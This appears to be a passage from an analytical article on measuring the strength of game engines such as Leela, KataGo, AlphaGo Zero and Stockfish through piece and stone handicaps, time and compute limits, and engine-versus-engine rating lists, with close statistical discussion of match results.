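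With so few games, that gap could be chance, but Kaufman has found the same pattern in the bots' other results. He attributes it to draws. The bot's settings treat every opponent as strong enough to score 50%, so when the opening goes badly for the bot, it often repeats moves and allows an early draw. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose.

For a break-even rating, the most useful opponents are therefore those who actually score about 50%. Nobody in Jerusalem formed such a group, since even the titled players scored only 32%. Kaufman's estimates for classical chess, drawn from this event and earlier games, are as follows:

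| Handicap | Break-even rating (FIDE) | Typical level |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | About 2600 | Strong grandmaster |
| Rook | About 2400 | International master |
| Two knights | About 2000 | |

He would add about 100 points for a faster time control of 45+30, and another 100 for Fischer Random chess, in which the back-rank pieces start on shuffled squares.

The figure for rook odds has reasonable support, but the one for knight odds has less. Leela played only two knight-odds games in Jerusalem and won both, one of them against the top-rated player, an international master. Kaufman took that win as confirming his estimate, but even a system 500 points weaker than its opponent would win one game in twenty. Benjamin's match is better evidence. Leela's performance rating there was 2429, and adding the 150 points later gained from search contempt gives about 2580. That is close to 2600, although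 it adds a gain from online games to a result from classical ones.

Kaufman estimates Leela's rating at 2000 when it starts without two knights, but it performed at only 1743 over five games, with one win, three draws and one loss. He discounts this result because three of the games were against underrated juniors and one of the draws came from a computer crash. He may well be right, but his estimate is mostly judgement.

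### A queen for a knight

The second test was played online and at high speed. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive games against a bot that started without its queen, while the player started without the queen's knight. Entrants needed a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 and had 16 hours to finish. The bot, Leela, played White and took one or two seconds a move. It had no network for this handicap, so it used one trained for rook odds.

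The time control was 3+0 at first, with 2+1 and 1+2 also allowed. After 300 games against strong players, the bot was scoring over 86%, so Kaufman raised the limit to 3+1. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at that speed. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) lists only one player with a winning score, Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, who won 20–14. Felix Xie, an international master, was next, losing 25–32. Only two other players scored around 30% or better.

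Xiong's score puts him 62 points above the bot, but it doesn't firmly establish that he was the better player. If none of the 34 games were drawn, a player exactly as strong as the bot would score 20 or more about one time in five. Several players tried for the prize, and anyone who fell behind could try again, so someone was likely to get lucky eventually. Xiong had a losing record on his first day.

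Over all the games at 3+1, the bot's performance rating was about 2614 using its opponents' FIDE classical ratings, 2582 using their FIDE blitz ratings, 2860 using Lichess blitz and 3036 using Chess.com blitz. These figures differ by up to 454 points because each belongs to a different rating pool, so a break-even rating means little unless the pool is named.

Kaufman's next challenge, which opened on 21 March 2026, removed both of Leela's knights. Games were played at 3+0, and the challenge offered a prize to the first player to have at least ten wins and more wins than losses. In test games at 3+1 a few days earlier, the international master Kacper Drozdowski had beaten the double-knight bot convincingly, which he hadn't managed against the queen-for-knight bot. No result of the challenge seems to have been published.

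### How much depends on the clock

The bots move within a second or two whatever the time control, so a slower game mainly helps the human. Kaufman compared the Jerusalem games with 59 blitz games, mostly at 3+2, that grandmasters from the world's top 50 had played against the rook-odds bot. Leela won 39 of these, drew 11 and lost 9 against an average rating of 2714. Its performance rating was 2909, about 600 points higher than the 2321 in classical chess.

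Humans are usually estimated to play about 500 points better in classical chess than in blitz, and odds may not widen that gap. Kaufman concludes that they do, but his comparison is flawed because the blitz opponents were on average almost 550 points stronger than the Jerusalem field, and the bot's performance rises with the strength of its opponents. If only the titled players in Jerusalem are counted, the gap falls to 492 points, about the normal figure, and those players were still more than 400 points weaker than the blitz players.

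Small changes to the clock matter too. In the queen-for-knight challenge, the bot performed over 100 points better at the faster controls than at 3+1 (three minutes plus one second a move). Beating it took more than 70 moves on average, so an extra second a move gave the human over a minute more. Practice probably explains some of the difference, because most entrants played their slower games after their faster ones.

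The clock can also serve as the handicap. Any player strong enough to win at knight odds in a long game has an equal chance at some shorter time limit, which Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* calls the "fair time control". Navara's was around 3+1 in March 2024. Kaufman guessed 10+5 for Nakamura in May 2025, but nobody has tested this guess with a match. A reader of Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* objected that it would require Nakamura to play 338 points better at 10+5 than at 3+2, which seemed far too much.

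### What a missing piece is worth

If each handicap lowered an engine's rating by a fixed number of points, adding those points to its break-even rating would give its strength in even games. *What is the biggest odds that engines will be able to beat*, a discussion begun by Blass, quotes a table from the chess program Aquarium that puts a missing knight at 800 points and a missing rook at 1,250. Adding these to Kaufman's estimates for Leela puts that strength at 3400 using the knight figure and 3650 using the rook figure.

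Kaufman's estimates imply that rook odds are worth only 200 points more than knight odds, and Nakamura's two matches give about the same difference, but Aquarium's table gives 450, so the estimates and the table can't both be right. The traditional values of 3 pawns for a knight, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen don't settle the matter, because Kaufman considers them endgame values. For the starting position he suggests about 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen, taking the pawn in front of the king's bishop as 1. A rook usually does little in the opening, so its absence matters less at first.

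The effect of a handicap also depends on the engine, as Joshi's queen-odds results show most clearly. With ordinary search, Leela did better with 800 nodes than with 20,000, although the longer search is stronger in normal chess. Ranking the two settings by their results at odds would therefore put the weaker one first.

Most of the 430-point gain between the Navara and Liang matches probably came from retraining the network for odds. The progress since 2024 therefore shows that Leela became much better at playing without a knight, but it is weak evidence about whether Leela improved at normal chess. A break-even rating reflects the best result anyone has yet achieved with an engine at a given handicap, rather than a fixed property of the engine.

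Human skill at odds chess also varies separately from ordinary chess skill. Uri Blass, who organised the Jerusalem event, doubts that the best player in normal chess would also be the best at bullet with an extra queen, and wouldn't be surprised if someone rated 2600 did better than Carlsen. *Navara vs Leela Knight Odds Match* (Smith, 2024) argues that removing a piece disrupts the patterns a grandmaster relies on, so the human receives slightly less than a full knight's advantage. If so, the advantage should grow with practice. Blass expects that top players who scored 50% at some handicap would learn from the games and do better in a rematch. Navara's preparation fits that view, as does Xiong's comment that his many bullet games against the queen-odds bot had helped him.

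### Strength or traps

Critics argue that these matches measure how well an engine sets traps for humans rather than how well it plays chess. M. Ansari, a member of the TalkChess forum, wrote after Nakamura's rook-odds match that the bot plays the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest, which works against humans but probably not against other engines. Another member, Graham Laight, pointed out that with queen-for-knight odds the engine can't win, or even draw, unless the human blunders.

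Laight's point is correct, but it also applies to level games. If level chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts believe, nobody wins a level game unless the opponent makes a mistake. Odds games require bigger mistakes. In a lost position, every move loses against perfect play, so the engine needs another way to choose. *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (Kaufman, 2024) argues that when two moves are equally good against perfect play, the better one is the move with the higher expected result, which may depend on the opponent.

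That doesn't explain why Leela also plays objectively worse moves. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains them with the game of rock-paper-scissors. Choosing at random is safe against everyone but takes no advantage of an opponent who always plays rock. Always playing paper beats that opponent but loses to anyone who notices and switches to scissors. Similarly, Leela will retreat a knight to a poor square to avoid an exchange. A strong engine would probably punish the retreat, but a human often won't.

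Kaufman replies that avoiding exchanges is sound against anyone, because being behind 9 units to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4. He also says the odds bots are far better than normal engines at giving odds to a program trained on human games. He thinks their advantage is probably smaller against traditional engines, but still clear. Traditional engines are the most important test, because a bot that only set traps for humans should lose its advantage against an opponent that doesn't fall for them. But Kaufman is less sure about that case, and he published no scores with his claim.

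Christopher Whittington, who has written chess programs since 1980, dismissed blitz results in *Queen for Knight challenge* (2026) because simple oversights are too common at that speed, and he asked for games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman answered that titled players rarely agree to long games for small prizes, and that undetected cheating becomes more likely as games get slower. He accepted that a human loss at full queen odds usually involves a fairly obvious blunder, but said that at smaller odds humans lose through a mixture of blunders and being gradually outplayed.

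The Jerusalem games support him on that last point. Kaufman checked them with Lichess's accuracy score, which uses the engine Stockfish to grade each player's moves out of 100. No human won with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90 to 92%. Each human had 90 minutes and an extra rook. According to Kaufman, they rarely lost through obvious blunders. More often, the bot kept the position so complicated that they eventually missed something a master would usually find with enough time.

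## Handicap stones in Go, and limits on the machine's time and compute

Go players use handicaps routinely, while chess players seldom practise odds games. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A clearly weaker player takes Black and starts with two or more stones already on the board. Among amateurs, the handicap is traditionally one stone for each rank between the players. A professional who takes a two-stone handicap against an engine is therefore playing a familiar kind of game.

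### Stones, points and komi

Black moves first, which is an advantage, so in an even game White receives compensation points called komi. Go players now consider a komi of about 7.5 points fair, and the half point prevents draws. In a handicap game White usually gets only half a point.

In an interview with Lantz in *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse estimates that a two-stone handicap is worth 18 or 18.5 points. He explains that it has the same effect as Black moving, White passing, and Black moving again, so Black gains one full pass, plus about half a pass from moving first without giving komi. Other estimates range from about 17 points (羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026) to 19, which a student got from his own engine and reported in a comment on an online course (Efimenko, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026).

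The conversion is rough. Morse also values a full stone at about 14 points, which would make one and a half passes worth 21 points.

Komi allows much finer steps than whole stones do. Playing without komi gives Black an advantage of about half a pass. For a bigger handicap, White can give Black points, which Go players call reverse komi. Morse takes 35 points when he practises against KataGo, a leading open-source engine, and still plays a normal opening. An organiser could in principle adjust the handicap a point at a time until the two sides scored equally.

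Chess has no equivalent. Kaufman's estimates for Leela drop by 200 to 400 rating points from one handicap to the next, with few natural steps in between. A chess game also ends only in a win, a draw or a loss, while a Go game played to the end has a margin in points. Because the handicap is measured in the same unit, the margin shows roughly how much of the head start the engine won back.

Neither scale converts into a fixed number of rating points. Beginners can lose 18 points on the board in a single exchange, so a two-stone handicap changes their chances only a little. Professionals rarely make mistakes that large, so two stones decide far more of their games.

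### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul, each with a two-stone handicap in his favor. According to Morse, this was the first serious match between the top human and a clearly superhuman Go engine. When AlphaGo played Ke Jie in 2017, many people still gave Ke a chance. Shin earned 250 million won, including his playing fees, and a car.

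Shin had five hours a game, followed by an overtime period of 30 seconds. KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. It ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards with 96 gigabytes of memory in total, according to IT之家's *韩国棋手申真谞再战围棋AI KataGo，受让两子扳平比分* (2026), which draws on the South Korean news agency Yonhap. The memory figure is second-hand, but it matches the 24 gigabytes on each card. These are consumer cards that went on sale in 2020, so KataGo was running on a powerful desktop machine, with far less computing power than a data centre.

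| Game | Result | Moves | Points Shin lost from his 18.5-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 | Unknown, as Shin resigned |
| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 | 7 |

KataGo opened the first game with a strange approach move. Morse says that Shin thought KataGo was playing to exploit him, and defended too much. Shin then felt he had to catch up, and started a fight in the centre that he lost. The computer estimate of his winning chances began at 99%, started to fall after move 70 and favoured KataGo by move 102. Such estimates come from an engine's games against itself, so the 99% did not predict a human's chances.

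In the second game Shin steered into the "flying knife", a long corner sequence that professionals study in advance. It lasted until move 53 and filled almost a quarter of the board, and his estimated chance of winning was still 99% when it ended. Later he cut off a group of white stones in the centre. That raised his lead from six points to eight but slightly lowered his estimated chance of winning, because the position became more complicated. It fell as low as 89% before he resolved the complications. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, describes this as the first win by any player over KataGo in an official game, and notes that Shin had a two-stone handicap.

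The third game had no major fight. Shin built a large area from the top of the board to the centre, turned it into territory and kept most of his lead, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

A score of 2–1 proves very little. If the handicap had made the sides equal, Shin would have won at least two of the three games half the time. The rating formula puts him 120 points ahead of KataGo under these conditions, but the 95% lower bound is 322 points behind and the 95% upper bound is 705 points ahead. Even with a 20% chance in each game, he would win the match about one time in ten.

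Morse points out that Shin lost only seven points in the third game, about the size of normal komi. Taken literally, this suggests that Shin could have kept the game close as Black with no komi and no extra stones. Morse calls that idea absurd, and there are good reasons to agree. The third game was Shin's best of the three. He was also giving up points on purpose to simplify the position, which makes sense only with a lead. With a smaller head start, he would have had to play riskier moves.

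Some coverage left out the handicap stones, at least in the headline. 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) presents Shin in its headline as the first human to break through KataGo's wall and gives the handicap only in the summary. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, doesn't mention it either. 김 (2026), in *신진서가 꺾은 바둑 AI '카타고'…알파고와 무엇이 다른가*, explains Shin's victory without mentioning that he started two stones ahead.

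After the first game, the same omission made KataGo look weaker than it was. The summary of *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) presents the result as another human defeat by AI, like Lee Sedol's loss to AlphaGo in 2016. But Lee lost on even terms, whereas KataGo beat a stronger player after giving him a lead of about 18 points.

### Other games with handicap stones

Most of the earlier evidence comes from casual games. FineArt, another leading engine, gives two stones to any professional who challenges it on the Fox Go server, with one minute a move for each side. Morse says it usually wins more than 90% of these games, and slightly fewer against the very best players. A 90% score corresponds to a lead of 382 rating points even after giving the stones. Professionals who beat it usually win by no more than a few points, so a margin of 11.5 would be extraordinary. KataGo had also won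 the great majority of its two-stone games against professionals, according to the newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which 观察者网 cites. Before the Seoul match, many people in Korean Go would have counted a single human win as a success.

If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 10%, the same as an average professional's against FineArt, he would have won at least two of three games only 2.8% of the time. Something about the player or the conditions probably raised his chance above 10%.

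A test event in April 2026 called BlueSpot used larger handicaps, changing the number of stones after each game. Professionals had five minutes each, plus three overtime periods of 30 seconds. xela (2026), in *Code Name*, a forum thread, gives this tally:

| Stones | Games | Human wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 (lost on time) |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

Adjusting the handicap after each game is a sensible way to find the break-even point, but seven games are far too few. Humans did better with four stones than with five in these games, which is surely chance. Before the event, xela expected the handicap to be three or four stones, based on 2024 games between a player named Nakane and KataGo.

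The professionals at BlueSpot seem to have needed more handicap stones than Shin did. But they had only minutes to think while he had hours, so we can't use the difference in stones to measure how much stronger he is.

KataGo now gives two stones to the world's best player. A decade or so earlier, before AlphaGo, the best programs had beaten professionals of the highest rank, 9-dan, only when the programs received handicaps of four or five stones, according to *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*. The gap has therefore moved by six or seven stones. Few other measurements in Go cover the whole period, because humans would have won almost every level game at the start and machines almost every one at the end.

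### Stones, clock or preparation

Shin needed the lead that the two stones gave him. In both of his wins, KataGo gained points over the course of the game, 14 in one and seven in the other. He would very probably have lost both games on level terms, since even seven points is about the whole value of moving first.

It is harder to judge how much the limit on KataGo's time helped Shin. In the second game, KataGo's 145 moves took at most 48 minutes out of 4 hours and 50 minutes, so Shin spent at least 100 seconds a move on average. He had far longer to think than professionals get against FineArt. If KataGo had also been allowed to calculate during Shin's turns, it could have had up to six times as much thinking time, although it would have spent much of that time on replies that Shin didn't play. Morse says that people who ran KataGo at home with longer searches got some moves that differed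 from those in the match, but nobody has shown that those moves would have won.

Morse also thinks that Shin calculated better than KataGo, and that KataGo's real advantage was in judging which of several promising positions was best. That judgement comes largely from its neural network, so cutting KataGo's search may have weakened it less than one would expect.

Another setting, KataGo's handicap mode, may have mattered more. Its developers trained this mode by having copies with many playouts (simulated continuations) play against copies with few. When an operator switches it on, KataGo plays as if it can look further ahead than its opponent, and tries aggressive moves that a weaker player would struggle to answer. Leela's contempt setting and odds training serve a similar purpose. Morse understands that the mode was off in Seoul, although KataGo's odd opening move in the first game had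 made him think it was on. He considers that move astonishingly unlikely with the mode off, and hasn't been able to explain it.

Shin's account is consistent with KataGo having played without its handicap mode. He told reporters that when Go engines are behind, they keep choosing safe moves that limit their losses, where a human would gamble. 김 reports that Shin gave up his usual attacking style, avoided complicated fights and defended his lead.

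His preparation clearly helped in the second game. He had studied the flying knife sequence, which took up 53 moves and a large part of the board, and he kept his lead through it. Preparation may not have won him the match, though, because more than 230 moves of that game were still to come. The organisers could have made his memory less useful by varying the opening position.

The sponsors want to repeat the match every year. Morse has heard that next time KataGo may have its handicap mode on and may calculate during its opponent's turns, with the handicap still at two stones. If both settings change and Shin loses, the result won't show which change made the difference. Changing one setting at a time would be more informative, but three games a year would still be too few to detect any but a very large effect.

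### Less time, or a smaller computer

Limits on time and compute (the amount of calculation an engine may do) work between two machines as well as between a machine and a human. Both engines start from the normal position, so neither has to play a lost game. Organisers can adjust the handicap as finely as they like by limiting the seconds, the number of positions searched or the hardware.

The effect of such a limit depends on where it starts. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), DeepMind's Silver, Huang and colleagues rated the original AlphaGo on a single machine with different numbers of graphics processors:

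| Graphics processors | Elo rating | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2181 | |
| 2 | 2738 | 557 |
| 4 | 2850 | 112 |
| 8 | 2890 | 40 |

The gain from the first doubling probably overstates the value of search, because all four versions had 48 ordinary processors and 40 search threads, and a single graphics processor was too slow to keep them supplied. But the gains also shrank when the team spread AlphaGo over many machines and increased the processors and search threads together. Going from 64 graphics processors to 112 added 142 points, from 112 to 176 added 61, and from 176 to 280 added 28. That is about 176, 94 and 42 points per doubling.

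Extra search time brings diminishing gains because the engine changes its chosen move less and less often. It corrects blunders in the first extra seconds, and after that it mostly confirms the move it had already picked.

Chess programmers traditionally expected a gain of 50 to 70 Elo points from each doubling of speed. The gain is smaller near the top, where most games are drawn. In 2018, DeepMind's AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, the leading traditional engine of two years before. It won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, which is a lead of only 52 points. With that many draws, winning all the remaining 161 games would have raised the lead to only 56 points.

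The same project also tried time odds. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when the odds reached 30 to 1. Cutting the time by a factor of 30 takes almost five halvings, so AlphaZero lost roughly 11 points per halving on average. The factor of 30 shows AlphaZero's advantage much more clearly than the 52-point lead does.

That figure is a ratio of thinking times, though, and the two programs ran on different kinds of hardware. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. Limiting both to the same number of positions would have been an enormous handicap for Stockfish, which used far less computation to evaluate each one. Two engines can be given equal time, equal numbers of positions or equally expensive hardware, and the winner may depend on which is made equal. This problem disappears when both sides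 are copies of one program, but the gain from extra search then usually looks bigger than it would against other opponents, because the copy with more time finds nearly everything the other finds and a bit more.

Limiting a program's hardware can show the point at which it is evenly matched with humans, too. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) measured how Stockfish's strength falls as its computing power shrinks, and extrapolated the results to old computers. He estimated that Stockfish could match Kasparov's rating on a 100-megahertz 486, an ordinary personal computer chip from 1994, three years before Kasparov lost to Deep Blue. The estimate is extrapolated rather than based on matches against humans, but it is consistent with Pocket Fritz's success on a phone.

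Hippke also found that neural-network engines lost strength faster than traditional ones on slower hardware, so an engine that wins on a modern graphics card could lose to the same opponent on an old processor. A single rating or time handicap would not show this. A fuller measurement would plot each engine's strength at several levels of compute and show where the curves cross.

### Playing without search

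The strictest limit is to forbid the engine from looking ahead at all. Its neural network processes the current position once, and the engine plays the move the network rates highest.

AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself, was much stronger with search than without it. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) rated the full program at 5185 and its network alone, without search, at 3055. The network alone was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, which ran on many machines and was rated 3144. The version that beat Lee Sedol was rated 3739.

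The gap of 2,130 points is too large to measure directly, because the network alone would be expected to win only about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The ratings therefore depend on games against players of intermediate strength, as Ford's condition requires.

By a rough calculation, each doubling of the number of simulations added about 150 points on average. The full program had five seconds a move in these games, and in training it took about 0.4 seconds to run 1,600 simulations. At that speed, it could run about 20,000 in five seconds, which is a little over 14 doublings from a single evaluation of the position. If the final, larger network ran at half the speed, the average would be about 160 points, so the estimate doesn't depend much on the exact speed.

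*Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a network with 270 million parameters that reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans. The team trained it to predict Stockfish's evaluations of moves in positions from ten million games. The network plays without search, but Stockfish used a great deal of search to produce those evaluations.

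Against other bots on the same site, its rating was only 2299. The researchers suggest that humans often resign lost positions, while bots play on and give the network a chance to lose a game it was winning. The two groups also form largely separate rating pools. As with Leela's odds bots, the handicapped system's strength depends heavily on its opponents.

A limit on search during a game also leaves out the computation used in training. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that in the board game Hex, ten times as much training compute could replace about 15 times as much compute during play, until no search remained. Two engines with equal thinking time may therefore have used very different amounts of total computation to reach the same move.

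### Limits meant to make a contest fair

Some limits are meant to make a contest fair. The organiser decides in advance which advantages shouldn't count, removes them and reports the score, whereas an organiser who wants to measure a system's lead reports the handicap that makes the score even.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, needed limits of the second kind. Players command whole armies in real time, so a program could win without better strategy by clicking faster and more accurately than any human. In a January 2019 demonstration, AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each. It averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than its opponents, but critics pointed to short bursts of actions in battle that no human could have matched. It also saw more of the map at once than a human player could. One of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, beat a new version that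 had to move a camera around as humans do.

For AlphaStar's later games on the public server, DeepMind kept the camera restriction and allowed at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reported that AlphaStar then ranked above 99.8% of active players. It still lost some games, so its rating among humans was meaningful.

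That rating applies to AlphaStar with this cap. The cap equals 264 actions a minute, although one of AlphaStar's actions can count as up to three on the game's own counter. Because the cap limits only the total over five seconds, AlphaStar can still act in bursts within that time. The cap also doesn't limit accuracy, whereas a human who makes 22 actions in five seconds will misclick some of them.

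The rules of the Seoul match mixed two purposes, measurement and fairness. Efimenko writes that the stones and Shin's extra time were meant to give both sides roughly equal chances, which is how an organiser would set up a measurement. But the rule that stopped KataGo from calculating during Shin's turns could equally have been about fairness. If the sponsors lift that rule next year without changing the number of stones, KataGo will be stronger at the same stone handicap.

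## Rating superhuman engines against one another

Developers can handicap a machine until a human can score against it, or they can leave it at full strength and test it against other machines. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that programs trained far beyond human level can only really be tested against each other.

This works because the best engines still take points from one another. In *Diary STC rating list*, Schröder (2026) reports a test in which a new version of Stockfish, the leading open-source chess engine, played 27,000 fast games, 3,000 against each opponent. Stockfish scored 64%, which puts it 100 rating points above its average opponent. One opponent, Reckless, won 256 of its games against Stockfish, drew 2,074 and lost 670. Each engine beat the other, so there are chains of wins in both directions, as Ford's condition requires.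 The results put Reckless 48 rating points below Stockfish, give or take about 7, a gap that games against humans could not measure.

### What AlphaGo Zero's rating rests on

DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero and used the same method to rate the stronger one at 5185. The weaker one won 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

| Version of AlphaGo Zero | Training | Opponent | Score | Lead implied by the score |
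|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 | At least 607 |
| Larger network | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 | 363 |

The rating of 5185 belongs to the larger version of AlphaGo Zero and comes from a separate tournament, played at five seconds a move, that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. In that tournament AlphaGo Master was rated 4858 and AlphaGo Lee 3739, which put AlphaGo Lee 1,446 points behind AlphaGo Zero. With that gap, AlphaGo Lee would win about one game in 4,100. A hundred games are too few to measure such a gap, because even a 1,000-point lead would produce a 100–0 score 73% of the time.

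A forum post, *AlphaZero paper published in journal*, rates the smaller version at about 4350, which is 611 points above AlphaGo Lee. That is almost exactly the smallest lead consistent with a 100–0 score at the 95% confidence level, so the rating may well be too low.

The 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee combines a 327-point gap between AlphaGo Zero and Master with a 1,119-point gap between Master and AlphaGo Lee. The head-to-head match between AlphaGo Zero and Master supports the 327-point figure. A lead of that size predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89, although the match allowed two hours a side and the ratings came from games played at five seconds a move.

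The second step is harder to check. With a gap of 1,119 points, AlphaGo Lee would beat Master about once in 630 games, and no other program in the tournament had a rating between theirs. Silver and colleagues' account of the tournament doesn't include the number of games. They calculated the ratings with BayesElo, which uses a Bayesian prior to keep ratings finite. More than three quarters of the total gap therefore depends on rare upsets, the prior, or both.

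The link to human ratings is weaker still. The team fixed the ratings of four older programs at earlier values and added the results of two matches against humans, AlphaGo's 5–0 win over Fan Hui and its 4–1 win over Lee Sedol. They explain that without these matches, "self-play bias" would have made the ratings unrealistically high. Games between related programs exaggerate the gap in strength, just as games between copies of one program exaggerate the value of extra search. Ten games against humans thus support a scale on which *truth from zero* (2017) places AlphaGo Zero over 1,500 points above the best human.

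### Rating lists, patches and tournaments

Volunteers run large public rating lists for chess engines. The blitz list of CCRL (2026), a group of engine testers, covered 1,961,809 games between 2,782 programs by 16 May. Each side gets the equivalent of two minutes plus one second a move on a particular older Intel processor, opening moves come from a shared book, and engines may not calculate during the opponent's turn. CEGT, a similar group, had collected about 2.1 million games by February (Schüle, 2026, in *CEGT*). These standard conditions make it possible to compare thousands of programs, including many that never play each other.

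Stockfish's developers need to measure much smaller differences. They improve the program through small changes called patches, and a good patch gains 0.5 to 2 Elo points, according to a contributor to *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*. A version one Elo point stronger than its predecessor scores 50.14% against it. If half the games end in draws, measuring that gain to within one point takes about 230,000 independent games.

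The developers play fewer games by not fixing the number in advance. Their testing system, Fishtest, uses a sequential probability ratio test. Suppose the two hypotheses are that a patch gains nothing and that it gains two points. Fishtest calculates how probable the results so far are under each hypothesis, divides the second probability by the first, and takes the natural logarithm. Games continue until this number reaches 2.94, when the patch passes, or −2.94, when it fails. The limit of 2.94 is ln(0.95/0.05), which keeps the chance of passing a patch that gains nothing, or of failing one that gains two points, at about 5%.

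If half the games are drawn, a patch that really gains two points needs about 80,000 games on average to pass. A test of fixed length would need about 160,000 to be equally reliable. A patch that loses two points usually fails after about 30,000.

AlphaGo Zero's training used a cruder test. Each new network played 400 games against the current best one and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them, which corresponds to a lead of about 35 Elo points. This threshold was good enough while the program was improving quickly, but it would reject nearly every useful change to Stockfish. Both tests compare a program with an earlier version of itself, so self-play bias affects both.

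The strongest engines also meet in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where the two best play a 100-game Superfinal. In Season 29, which ended in April 2026, Stockfish beat Reckless 59–41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. It was Stockfish's twelfth title in a row, according to Chessdom. The score implies a lead of 63 Elo points, with a margin of error of roughly 55 if the games were independent.

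Shorter contests between the same engines were much less informative. Stockfish had beaten Reckless only 4.5–3.5 in the qualifying division, as Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports. Leela finished third there but scored 50% against Stockfish, so Uski (2026, in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*) suggested that it might have been a better challenger. Uri Blass replied that the division had too few games to be meaningful, and looked instead at Leela's last three Superfinals against Stockfish, in which it scored 42.5, 41.5 and 43. Reckless's 41 is slightly worse, but differences that small mean little in 100-game matches.

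### Draws and the second ceiling

Thirty-six draws in a hundred games is a low figure for engines this strong. From the normal starting position, or any other balanced one, top engines now draw almost every game against similar opponents at rapid or slower time controls, according to Stockfish's own FAQ. This creates a second ceiling. If a fraction d of the games are draws, even an engine that wins all the others scores only 1 − d/2, so its lead cannot exceed:

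D = 400 × log10((2 − d)/d)

Even if the stronger engine wins every game that isn't drawn, the measured Elo gap between two engines can be at most 191 points when half their games are drawn, and 35 points when 90% are.

Regan (2014), in *The New Chess World Champion*, applied similar reasoning to the whole scale. If a human rated 2800 can draw one game in 50 against an engine, the engine's rating can't go above about 3600. To reach 4000, the engine could concede only one draw in 500 to that human. The best engines were then rated around 3300, and Regan suggested that they could perhaps already draw one game in five against any opponent, in which case no player could ever exceed 3700. The ratings above 4000 on some current lists don't refute the argument, because each list sets its own scale.

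Engine ratings were crowded together on Schüle's list from February 2026. Stockfish 18 was fourth with 3612 and Quanticade 3.0 was 34th with 3570, a gap of only 42 points across 30 places. Each rating had a margin of error of 11 or 12 points.

There can be strong evidence that one engine is better than another even when the rating gap is small. Stockfish's FAQ gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, which implies a lead of only 60 points. If the two engines were equal, a given one would win at least 19 of the 21 decisive games only about once in 9,000 matches, so the winner is almost certainly stronger.

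Organisers reduce draws by starting games from positions in which White already has a clear advantage. The two engines play each position twice, swapping colours, so neither benefits overall. On Stockfish's scale, an advantage of 1.0 means White wins half the time against an equal opponent. Near that point, slightly better attack or defence can change the result.

Stefan Pohl, an engine tester, compiled a widely used set of opening positions. He took the first six or eight moves of human games in which both players were rated at least 2200, had an engine evaluate the resulting positions for about 80 days, and kept those in which White stood better by a chosen amount. In *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, he then ran Stockfish 16 against Torch 1, another top engine, with different sets of openings. Each row below covers 1,000 games at the same time control.

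| White's advantage at the start | Stockfish's wins, draws and losses | Stockfish's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, first set | 64, 916, 20 | 15 |
| Balanced, second set | 78, 911, 11 | 24 |
| 0.85 to 0.94 | 335, 569, 96 | 85 |
| 0.95 to 1.04 | 415, 426, 159 | 92 |
| 1.05 to 1.14 | 430, 329, 241 | 67 |

Changing only the openings widened the Elo gap between these two programs from 15 points to 92. An Elo difference predicts results only under the conditions that produced it, so neither number is the true gap.

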